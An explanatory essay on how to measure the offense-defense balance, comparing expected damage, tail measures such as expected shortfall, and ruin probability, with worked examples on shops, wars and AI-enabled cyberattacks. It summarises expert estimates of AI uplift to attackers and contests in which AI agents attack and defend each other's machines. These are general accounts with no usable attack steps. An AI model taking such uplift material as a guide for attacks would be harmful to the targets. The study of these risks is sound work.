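# Measuring the offense-defense balance by expected damage, tail losses or the probability of irreversible ruin

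## What is the offense-defense balance, and which outcome does it measure?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. A technology favors offense if it makes attacking easier relative to defending, and favors defense if it does the opposite. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars asked whether the weapons and fortifications of a period made conquest easy or hard. Writers on security have since applied it to computer networks, drones, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI).

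AI has renewed interest in the offense-defense balance because the same tool can serve both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that software for finding security flaws can help a criminal break into a system or help its owner repair the flaw first. Which side gains more depends partly on the facts and partly on how analysts add up harm, since a technology can reduce losses in most years and still raise the chance of a disastrous one. Analysts can measure expected damage (the probability-weighted average of losses over a period), tail losses (the rare, very large ones) or the probability of ruin (the chance, within a stated period, of a loss from which the system being studied cannot recover). The standard definitions of the balance don't specify which measure to use.

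### Definitions built on conquest

Modern work on the offense-defense balance goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats as the founding text. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when a state finds it easier to destroy its rival's army and seize its land than to defend its own. He split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. The second is whether it is better to strike first, given the forces both sides already have.

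Most later authors kept only the question about money. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the balance as the amount that a state must invest in offence to offset an adversary's investment in defence. In an example from an earlier article of his, an attacker needs $3 million of military capability to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use nearly the same ratio, dividing the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. Lynn-Jones's version implies that the ratio is fixed, so if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million must beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, which allows it to change as the defender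 spends more.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, offers two measures of the offense-defense balance. The first is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The second is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Van Evera adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending in absolute terms, so when he calls a period "offense dominant" he means that conquest was easier than usual.

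Lynn-Jones describes how one might quantify the offense-defense balance. Each year an army would stage the same battle at a training centre. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on weapons and troops at current prices, and the attacking commander would get increasing sums until the attackers won every time, or 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's balance. Lynn-Jones says any threshold would work if it stayed the same from year to year.

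Each of these definitions treats the outcome as territory or victory, which an attacker either gets or does not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and organisations that lag in cyber defence, still explains the term as the comparative investment each side needs to attain victory, though it is unclear what victory means when a criminal gang locks a hospital's files.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's formalism

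Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted a definition general enough for cases like that one. They insist that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. Their formalism has three ingredients. A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's. Either can stand for money, for capabilities such as armoured divisions, or for the utility that each side gives up by investing. S measures how well the attack succeeds. Luck plays a part in any attack, so the same A and D can lead to different values of S, and Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore work with its expected value:

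E[S] = F(A, D)

The function F takes a pair of investments and returns the attacker's expected degree of success. Economists who study conflict call this a contest success function and usually give it a yes-or-no outcome, but Garfinkel and Dafoe allow any measure of success.

They derive two metrics from F, which generalise the older definitions. For the *ratio-for-success*, one picks a target level of expected success, s, finds the smallest attacking investment that reaches it, and divides the defender's investment by that amount:

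ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

A larger number means an easier attack. Apart from being upside down, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is the special case in which success is a yes-or-no matter and the target is certainty. For *success-from-a-ratio*, one fixes the ratio of investments instead. If the defender spends r times as much as the attacker, the attacker can expect

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

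Van Evera's chance of conquest between states with comparable resources is an instance of this, with r close to 1.

Suppose a hospital spends D = $2 million on protecting its network, and a gang spends A trying to break in. Let S be 1 if the gang succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let F(A, D) = A/(A + D), with A and D in millions of dollars. To have a 75 per cent chance of getting in, the gang must spend $6 million, because 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The ratio-for-success is therefore 2/6, or one third. If the gang matches the hospital's budget, success-from-a-ratio at r = 1 is 2/(2 + 2), or one half. Now suppose the gang gets a tool that makes each dollar it spends as effective as three. It then needs $2 million for a 75 per cent chance, so the ratio-for-success rises from one third to 1. At equal budgets, its chance of success rises from one half to three quarters. The tool shifts the balance towards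 offence on both metrics.

In this example doubling both budgets would change nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that real contests often behave differently. For example, half a wall along a border is close to useless, because the attacker goes round it, so completing the wall far more than doubles its value. Their models of ground invasions and of the search for unknown software flaws follow the same pattern. When both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first because they can exploit gaps in the defence, and defenders benefit later as they begin to close the last gaps. Whether a technology favours offence can therefore depend on how much each side is already spending.

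F describes a contest at stated levels of investment. It does not forecast the harm a society will suffer in a year, which also depends on how many people choose to attack and how much everyone spends. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Welfare in the model is highest when defence has a large advantage, because little spending is then enough to deter an attack. As offence gains, welfare falls and then partly recovers, so even in a very simple model, making attack easier can reduce total harm.

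### Loss distributions, tails and absorbing states

The choice of measure depends on S, the part of the formalism that a few ideas about losses help explain. A *loss distribution* is a list of the losses that could occur over a period and the probability of each. For example, we could count what happens to a thousand similar small shops, all equally exposed to crime, in one year before and one year after new tools reach both shopkeepers and criminals. The numbers in this example are made up.

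| What happens to the shop | Loss | Shops, year before | Shops, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | 900 | 952 |
| Smashed window and emptied till | £1,000 | 90 | 40 |
| Burglary of the whole stock | £20,000 | 9 | 5 |
| Arson; the shop never reopens | permanent closure | 1 | 3 |

Recoverable losses in the year before total £270,000 across a thousand shops, so the *mean* loss is £270 per shop. This is the expected damage, which from here on counts only recoverable losses unless the text says otherwise. Hardly any shop loses an amount close to the mean. Nine in ten lose nothing, and the nine big burglaries account for two thirds of the total. Those burglaries are in the *tail* of the distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, a few extreme events can make up much of the total, and one more can change the mean considerably.

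Arson differs from burglary in kind as well as in size because it can close a shop for good. A burgled shop can restock and have a better year, but a permanently closed shop can't recover even if crime later falls. Mathematicians call a condition that a process can enter but never leave an *absorbing state*. Ruin is this kind of state. For a shop it is closure, and for a country it might be conquest. For humanity it means extinction, or an equally permanent collapse or loss of control.

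Between the two years, expected damage falls from £270 to £140, and the probability of closure rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. To judge whether the new tools have helped the shopkeepers overall by adding closure to the other losses, we need a *price of ruin*, a finite sum that stands for the loss of the shop. At a price of £50,000, the overall average loss falls from £320 to £290, but at £100,000 it rises from £370 to £440. The break-even price is £65,000, but the crime figures don't determine what the price should be.

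### What gets averaged

Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave open how to measure success, S. They note that even for an ordinary invasion, it could be measured by the area or economic value of the land captured, or as a simple yes or no. Their formula works with any of these measures, and it also allows different measures of harm.

Let S be the money that the victims of an attack lose. Then E[S] is expected damage, and to say that a technology favours defence is to say that, for given investments, attacks now cost less on average. Let S instead be 1 if the attack causes losses above some limit, a billion dollars perhaps, and 0 if it does not. E[S] is then the probability of exceeding that limit, a simple way of looking at the tail. Finally, let S be 1 if the attack ends in ruin and 0 otherwise, and write p for the probability of ruin. The expected value is

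E[S] = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

So the ruin probability is itself an average, taken over a yes-or-no outcome. In the shop example it is one closure divided by a thousand shops, exactly the arithmetic that produced the £270. This removes one tempting way to frame the dispute, as a quarrel between people who trust averages and people who do not. An analyst who reports expected damage and one who reports ruin probability both average; they disagree about which quantity to average. (Expected shortfall, the average loss within a stated worst share of cases, does not come from a single fixed choice of S, because the cases that count as worst depend on the distribution.)

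The choice of S also affects which metric is usable. A ratio-for-success for breaking into a network makes sense with a target of 50 or 75 per cent. If S records ruin, there may be no budget that gives the attacker a 50 per cent chance, in which case the ratio is undefined at that target. The analyst then has to set a tiny target, such as 1 in 100,000, or switch to success-from-a-ratio and ask how likely ruin is at a given ratio of budgets. In an exercise of the kind Lynn-Jones imagined, nobody could repeat the battle often enough to detect even a tenfold change in such probabilities.

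Garfinkel and Dafoe define S as the attacker's success, which need not match the defender's loss. A gang that collects a ransom of $1 million may cause $20 million of disruption and gain nothing from the difference. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes this distinction in its model of attacks on fleets of AI systems. Attackers who want profit care about the value they can extract, which levels off as the harm grows, whereas disruptors put heavy weight on the harm itself and determine the tail losses. A balance calculated for profit-seeking attackers can therefore predict ordinary losses well but disasters poorly. This is one practical reason to specify the set of actors, as Garfinkel and Dafoe insist.

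Nuclear weapons show how much the offense-defense balance can depend on the choice of S. Lynn-Jones reports that most proponents of offense-defense theory regard these weapons as a huge shift towards defence, because a victim with a surviving arsenal can destroy its conqueror, which makes conquest no longer worthwhile. He calls them probably the best real example of near defence dominance. If S is territory taken, that verdict is hard to fault. But suppose S is 1 if a war destroys both countries and 0 otherwise. The arsenals that make conquest hopeless also make this outcome possible, so averaging S means weighing how far deterrence lowers the chance of war against how much worse a war would be. The proponents' verdict might still hold after that comparison, but their definition doesn't include it.

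In the older literature, Van Evera and the political scientist James Fearon considered the risk of total defeat when asking what makes war likely, but neither proposed measuring the offense-defense balance by that risk. Van Evera observes that when conquest is easy, losses become harder to reverse, and a small loss can bring about a state's end. He also reports Fearon's objection that if easy conquest raises the risk of total defeat, it should make governments more careful about going to war. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe this as an argument about variance, since risk-averse leaders would want to avoid a wide spread of possible outcomes. Van Evera finds Fearon's logic sound but sees very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way.

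### One term, several outcomes

In cybersecurity, the term is used for so many outcomes that some authors doubt whether a single balance exists. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) proposes comparing the benefit of offence minus its cost with the benefit of defence minus its cost, but only for specific operations with specific goals. Her main case is Stuxnet, the cyberattack that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. A simple cost ratio would count Stuxnet as a win for defence. Slayton thinks this ratio is misleading on its own, because both sides valued what was at stake far more than what they spent, and an attacker who values the goal enough will accept the higher cost.

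Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, goes through the things that people use the term to describe:

- *Stability*, or how strongly the situation tempts either side to attack. This was the original use.
- *Expense.* Some take the fact that defenders outspend attackers as a sign that offence has the advantage, though estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by as much as six orders of magnitude.
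- *Extent of damage.* Cyberattacks have done substantial damage in money terms. Their military effects have been more muted, and many scholars describe them as small and reversible.
- *Vulnerability and coercion.* A weaker country may gain influence by threatening a richer country's many digital targets, even while the likelihood of an actual attack goes down.
- *Difficulty and inconvenience*, such as having to remember thirty passwords or work on computers cut off from the internet.

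Lohn concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible, or even desirable. He also doubts that asking which side is ahead is useful, because either way the goal is to develop technology and policy that push the balance further towards defence. Lynn-Jones reached a similar view about states in 2001, urging scholars to stop looking for "the" balance and accept that they had several theories.

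That advice works well as long as the outcomes on the list improve together. A patch that closes a flaw before anyone exploits it reduces expense, damage and vulnerability, so nobody needs to say which matters most. In the example of the shops, "further towards defence" has no clear meaning until someone decides whether to measure damage in pounds or in closures. This ambiguity arises within just one item on Lohn's list, the extent of damage.

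Bengio and colleagues also give no rule for weighing the likelihood of harms against their severity. They write that harms become "less likely and less severe" when the balance moves towards defence, and "more likely or more damaging" when it moves towards offence. In their glossary, they describe a shift towards defenders as attacks becoming "costlier or less consequential". The change from "and" to "or" is probably just loose wording, but it can change what counts as a shift towards defence. If AI made successful attacks rarer but the worst of them more severe, it would not meet the first description, which requires harms to become both less likely and less severe. Under the glossary's "or", a technology that made attacks "costlier" would count as a shift towards defence whatever it did to the worst case. They also define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity,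 without specifying how to combine the two. Multiplying them and adding up the results gives expected damage, while other combinations give more weight to severity.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* avoids the ambiguity by defining two steps separately. First, an attacker's action determines a distribution of harm. The organisation that deploys the AI systems then applies its own risk measure to that distribution, evaluated at the worst action available to the attacker in the model. The deployer has to choose and defend the risk measure, whereas the distribution is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to estimate.

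## When is average damage a good measure?

Expected damage is the most familiar way to summarize losses, and for many decisions it is also the most useful. Insurers, security departments and governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing harm, and they can budget for an average loss expressed in money.

One reason to use average damage is that averages add up. The expected loss of a city is the sum of the expected losses of its shops, firms and hospitals, even if the same criminals attack all of them. Most other summaries lack this property. Suppose two firms each have a 5 per cent chance of losing more than £1 million in a year. The chance that they lose more than £2 million between them could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent, depending on how their losses are related. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the additive property. For each route an attacker might take,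 its model multiplies the extra attempts that AI makes possible by their success rate and by the harm from each success, then combines the results into one total.

Expected damage is also in the same unit as the cost of defence. In the shop example, the nine big burglaries of the first year cost £180,000. Locks that prevented a third of them would save £60,000 a year on average, so they would be worth having at £50 a shop per year but not at £70. The same reasoning applies to a whole technology. If an AI tool raises expected damage by £100 a shop and profits by £300, shopkeepers gain £200 on average. An analyst who has only a probability of ruin can't make this comparison without putting a price on ruin.

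Finally, analysts can check an average against records. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes how an organisation might start with an estimate of how often incidents happen and a curve of industry losses per incident, simulate many years, and revise both the estimate and the curve as it records its own incidents and their costs. The records are better for costs than for likelihood. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), researchers have widely studied what cyber incidents cost, especially for insurance, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative.

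### When the average settles

How quickly the records reveal the average depends on the spread of losses and the number of cases. For one shop in the first year, the standard deviation of recoverable losses (a measure of their typical distance from the mean) is about £1,900, seven times the mean of £270. For the average over n independent shops, it is

σ/√n

where σ is the figure for a single shop. That gives £60 for 1,000 shops and £6 for 100,000. If expected damage rose from £270 to £300, the change would be hard to tell from chance in a town of 1,000 shops but obvious within a year in a city of 100,000.

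This result requires independence. If every pair of shops has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average becomes

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If the shops' losses have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average loss per shop is about £200 for 1,000 shops, and it never falls below £190 however many shops there are. A flaw in a till system that all the shops use could cause such a correlation. Expected losses would still add up correctly, but a single year's records would be a much less reliable guide to them. The variance, σ², must also be finite. In some heavy-tailed distributions it is not, and one new disaster can then shift the average even after a long record.

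The other two conditions concern what happens to the victims. The average describes a shop's long-run costs only if the shop recovers between losses. An owner with £15,000 in savings and no credit can't absorb a £20,000 burglary, so a loss counted as recoverable would end that business. Pooling losses can solve this problem. An insurer that collected £390 from each of 1,000 independent shops could pay for all their recoverable losses in roughly 97 years out of 100. Each owner would then face a steady cost close to the average. Without an insurer, a government or some other body to share the losses, no individual owner can choose to pay the average instead of risking the full loss.

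It also matters whose losses the average includes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that many firms may spend so little on security because their managers believe an attack is unlikely or would cost them little. In a British government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Firms are rarely liable for what a data breach costs their customers, so a firm's own expected damage can be much lower than society's. Past averages can also become outdated. Many weakly defended firms have escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets, but AI reduces the cost of attacking one more firm.

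### The SaferAI estimates

The most detailed attempt to calculate expected damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate it as a product of four factors:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

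One of their scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small firm by a criminal group of about ten people. They estimate that without AI there are about 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a success rate of roughly 10 per cent. That comes to 200 successful attacks a year. If each caused $500,000 of damage (an invented figure), expected damage would be $100 million a year. Doubling any one of the four factors would double the total.

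The success rate is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, because the attackers must complete them all. They have an estimated 60 per cent chance of getting into the network, then a 50 per cent chance of running their software, then a 70 per cent chance of gaining an administrator's powers. On these estimates, 21 per cent of attempts get past the first three steps, and several more steps follow.

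The inputs are rough even before the calculation accounts for AI. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and repeatedly narrow that number by group size, usual targets and methods until about 10 remain. They consider anything from 1 to 40 plausible. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400.

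They built nine scenarios, favouring kinds of attack that were already common, and rated attackers from OC1 (an amateur) to OC5 (the most capable state agencies). The table compares expected damage when attackers have the best AI of October 2025 and when they have no useful AI.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
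| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Theft of login details for resale | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

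To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. This took so much work that the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. On the ransomware scenario, which both the panel and the model assessed, the model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per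 cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. They fitted probability curves to each expert's answers, then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplied the values together to get a spread of results. Taking all the values in a draw from one expert matters because the estimates may be related. Someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing experts would hide that connection.

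The simulation produces a distribution of possible values for *expected* annual damage. A wide distribution means that the experts disagree or are unsure about the average, not that losses vary greatly from year to year. In almost every scenario the distribution widened as AI became more capable, and the human experts' distribution also became more heavy-tailed. Murray and colleagues call this an increase in tail risk. It is a reason to treat the averages with caution, but it doesn't show how bad the worst year would be.

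The comparison with the baseline is a ratio of two means, and these depend heavily on the high estimates. In the human panel's results, the mean lies above the middle half of the distribution, so at least three quarters of the simulated values are below it. The same sensitivity helps to explain the two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce expected damage. The language model judged that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study calculates the mean as

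mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose the baseline range for some factor is 1 to 55, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 16. If the estimate with AI has the same most likely value but a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. Expected damage would drop by more than a third only because the range is narrower.

Even if these estimates were perfect, they would cover only part of the offense-defense balance, because Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders might respond. They expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) shows how an average can change when only one side improves. In its illustrative model, the expected size of a system's exposed attack surface is 42 per cent without AI and 81 per cent when AI makes attackers four times as fast and defenders don't use it. The rate of successful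 exploits rises more than sixfold.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the method can help to compare risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how such estimates could identify the steps in an attack where defences would help most. Average damage is a good measure for both purposes. For rare disasters, Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the tail separately, since damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and experts find extreme events hard to judge intuitively. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

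### Contests between AI agents

Experiments can include both attackers and defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, the two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's machine and one defending its own. All the agents used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

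With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The results depended on what counted as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

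Defenders did significantly better than attackers when they only had to fix a flaw (p = 0.019). The difference disappeared when they also had to keep services running, partly because defending agents often changed unrelated settings and broke something. This requirement is reasonable because a hospital gains little from a secure system that its doctors can't use.

The results suggest near parity but don't establish it. With so few matches, the attackers' success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points lower to 22 points higher than the rate for defenders who kept services running. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and both the agents and their underlying model are now well out of date. A defender who fixed one flaw might still have left another open, so the first two rows of the table do not describe opposite outcomes of the same contest.

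The contests have clear strengths as evidence about typical cases. Both sides worked under the same time limit, and the researchers could count successes directly instead of asking experts to guess. An average also suits this setting unusually well, because each match put a limited number of points at stake and a team that lost could start the next match with a fresh machine. Repeating the experiment thousands of times would give a precise success rate for this kind of contest, but it would not show how much damage the same agents could do to a power grid.

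### Higher average welfare with one state fewer

Averages can be misleading even when we know them exactly. For example, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states whose total welfare follows a U-shaped curve. On the side where welfare recovers, the states go to war and one of them ceases to exist.

The model uses a number m for the offense-defense balance. An attacker with arms A has the following chance of defeating a defender with arms D:

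chance of victory = mA/(mA + D)

If the two sides are equally armed, the attacker wins 25 per cent of the time when m is 1/3, half the time when m is 1, and 90 per cent of the time when m is 9. The winner takes the loser's territory and no longer needs an army, and the loser gets nothing from then on.

As m rises from a low level, deterrence requires more arms, which leaves less for everything else, so welfare falls even though there is peace. Eventually no affordable army is enough to deter an attack and the states fight. If m rises well above 1, two things make the war less costly:

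- *Smaller armies.* When offence is very strong, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. For equally armed states, a 1 per cent increase in arms raises the chance of victory by about 0.25 percentage points when m is 1, but by only 0.09 points when m is 9. States therefore have less reason to put all their resources into the war.
- *Shorter wars.* Each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), and the war then continues. If an operation costs k, the expected cost of the war is k(m + 1)/m. This is 2k when m is 1 and about 1.1k when m is 9. (One version of the paper prints the fraction upside down, but the equations that precede it give this form.)

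Bressler and his co-authors illustrate the difference with Napoleon's campaigns. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia's long distances and poor supplies favoured the defender, so he assembled 685,000 men for that invasion, and he suffered by far the heaviest losses of any of his campaigns.

Total welfare can rise when a new weapon leads to war, as in this invented example. Suppose two states each have resources worth 1 a year and spend 0.4 of that on arms to keep the peace. They also split disputed benefits worth 0.5 a year equally, so each has an annual payoff of 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. Then a new weapon makes deterrence impossible, and they fight. The winner takes both states' resources and all of the disputed benefits, and no longer spends anything on arms. After lasting losses from the war of 0.3 a year, its annual payoff is 2 + 0.5 − 0.3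 = 2.2. The loser gets nothing, so the average across the two original states rises from 0.85 to 1.1. Total welfare is still higher, at about 20 compared with 17 under peace, even if both states spend everything they have on arms in the year of the war and value each later year 10 per cent less than the one before.

During the peace, neither state faced any risk of elimination. After the change, one of them is certain to disappear, and because they are identical, each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Analysts who agree on every fact in the model could therefore call the new weapon an improvement or a disaster, depending on whether they measure average welfare or a given state's probability of survival. The average includes the loser's missing payoffs but adds no further penalty for its elimination. A penalty of more than 0.5 a year would reverse the ranking of the two long-run outcomes,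 so the ranking depends on how bad elimination is judged to be beyond the lost payoffs.

The case for using the average has some merit here, because people can survive the end of their state. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives the example of Japan, where new siege cannons and permanent armies helped three warlords unify the country after more than a century of civil war, leading into the peaceful and prosperous Edo period. Most people in the defeated warlords' domains may well have gained from the ruin of those domains. But the model adds up the payoffs of states, so it doesn't measure how the inhabitants fared.

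The paper urges caution for several reasons. A voluntary union brings the benefits of unification without the war. Leaders have also often expected quick victories and got years of fighting, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914 and Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The results apply only if victory is worth the losses of the war, and the paper suggests that nuclear weapons may rule this out for a large share of the world's countries. The model also leaves out accidental nuclear war and the harm a nuclear war would do to countries that took no part in it.

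## What do tail measures such as expected shortfall add?

Expected damage gives one disaster costing $1 billion the same weight as a thousand incidents costing $1 million each. Many risk managers want to assess large disasters separately, because reserves and emergency services that cope with a thousand small incidents may fail in one large one. Tail measures summarise only the worst cases. The two best-known, value at risk and expected shortfall, come from finance. Regulators of dangerous industries and of AI have also written rules for the worst cases, which limit how often large accidents may happen or define what counts as a catastrophe.

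### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Let L be the loss over a period, and let p be the share of worst cases that an analyst wants to study, such as 5 per cent. *Value at risk* is the loss that L exceeds with a probability of no more than p:

VaR_p = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ p

When p is 5 per cent, this is the value at risk "at the 95 per cent level". *Expected shortfall* is the average loss within the worst share p:

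ES_p = (1/p) × ∫₀ᵖ VaR_u du

The integral takes the value at risk for every share u between 0 and p, and dividing by p gives the average.

In the shop example, the worst 5 per cent are 50 shops out of 1,000. If only recoverable losses are counted, nine of those 50 lost £20,000 each in the first year and the other 41 lost £1,000 each. Value at risk was therefore £1,000 and expected shortfall was £4,420. In the second year only 45 shops had a recoverable loss, so value at risk fell to zero and expected shortfall fell to £2,800.

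Value at risk was zero even though five shops lost their whole stock. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst cases and doesn't depend on how bad the others are. If each of those five burglaries had cost £2 million, value at risk would still have been zero, but expected shortfall would have been about £200,000.

### The coherence axioms

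Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. In terms of losses A and B and a measure ρ, they are:

- *Monotonicity.* If A is never larger than B, then ρ(A) ≤ ρ(B).
- *Translation invariance.* Adding a certain cost c adds exactly c to the risk, so ρ(A + c) = ρ(A) + c.
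- *Positive homogeneity.* Multiplying every loss by a positive number h multiplies the risk by h, so ρ(hA) = hρ(A).
- *Subadditivity.* The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(A + B) ≤ ρ(A) + ρ(B).

Value at risk has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose an attack has a 4 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year and causes a loss of 100 if it does. Its value at risk at the 95 per cent level is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5 per cent. With a second, independent attack of the same probability and loss, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, which is above 5 per cent, and the chance that both succeed is 0.16 per cent. The value at risk of the pair is therefore 100, although the separate values sum to 0.

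For one attack, the worst 5 per cent of cases consist of 4 percentage points with a loss of 100 and one with no loss, so expected shortfall is 80. For the pair, 0.16 points have a loss of 200 and the remaining 4.84 have a loss of 100:

ES = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2

This is well below 160, the sum of the separate figures, so it satisfies subadditivity. The table also includes a case in which the two attacks always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they exploit the same flaw.

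| Measure | One attack | Two independent attacks | Two attacks that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Value at risk (95 per cent) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall (95 per cent) | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

Expected damage is the same whether or not the attacks are linked. Value at risk actually falls when they are linked, because the chance of any loss drops back to 4 per cent. Only expected shortfall rises with the danger of a double loss. (Firms whose AI systems all run on one model are closer to the linked case, which can put a floor under their expected shortfall per firm.)

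Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call a measure that violates the coherence axioms a measure of risk at all, and compare using one to using a barometer to measure temperature. Their practical argument is about a bank with several branches. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, a regulator should be able to conclude that the whole bank has enough, but this can fail when risk is measured by value at risk. A government that assessed cyberattacks one sector at a time would have the same problem, since every sector could have a value at risk of zero while the country as a whole had a substantial one.

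Expected shortfall is subadditive, which means that the expected shortfall of two attacks combined is never higher than the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. Over a long series of simulated years, the average combined loss in the worst 5 per cent of years for the two attacks together is the first attack's average loss in those years plus the second's. Neither average can be higher than that attack's average loss in its own worst 5 per cent of years.

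*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, also by Acerbi and Tasche, shows that a simple average of every loss at or above value at risk can fail to be coherent when the loss distribution has jumps. For one attack with a value at risk of 0, this average covers every possible case and equals 4. For two independent attacks, it is about 102. Expected shortfall avoids the problem by counting only as many of the no-loss cases as are needed to fill the worst 5 per cent.

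### Heavy tails

Expected shortfall is most informative when losses are heavy-tailed. The standard model of such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α describes how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be exceeded when α is 2, but only ten times less likely when α is 1.

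Setting the probability equal to u and solving for x gives VaR_u = m × u^(−1/α). Putting this into the definition of expected shortfall gives, for α above 1,

ES_p = (m/p) × ∫₀ᵖ u^(−1/α) du = m × p^(−1/α) × α/(α − 1) = VaR_p × α/(α − 1)

The ratio between the two measures therefore depends only on α, not on the chosen percentile. When α is 1 or less, the integral and the mean are both infinite. The table shows the results at the 95 per cent level for attacks that each cost at least $1 million.

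| α | Mean loss | Value at risk | Expected shortfall | Expected shortfall ÷ value at risk | Share of expected damage from the worst 5 per cent of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5m | $2.7m | $4.1m | 1.5 | 14% |
| 2 | $2m | $4.5m | $8.9m | 2 | 22% |
| 1.5 | $3m | $7.4m | $22m | 3 | 37% |
| 1.1 | $11m | $15m | $168m | 11 | 76% |
| 1 | infinite | $20m | infinite | infinite | undefined |

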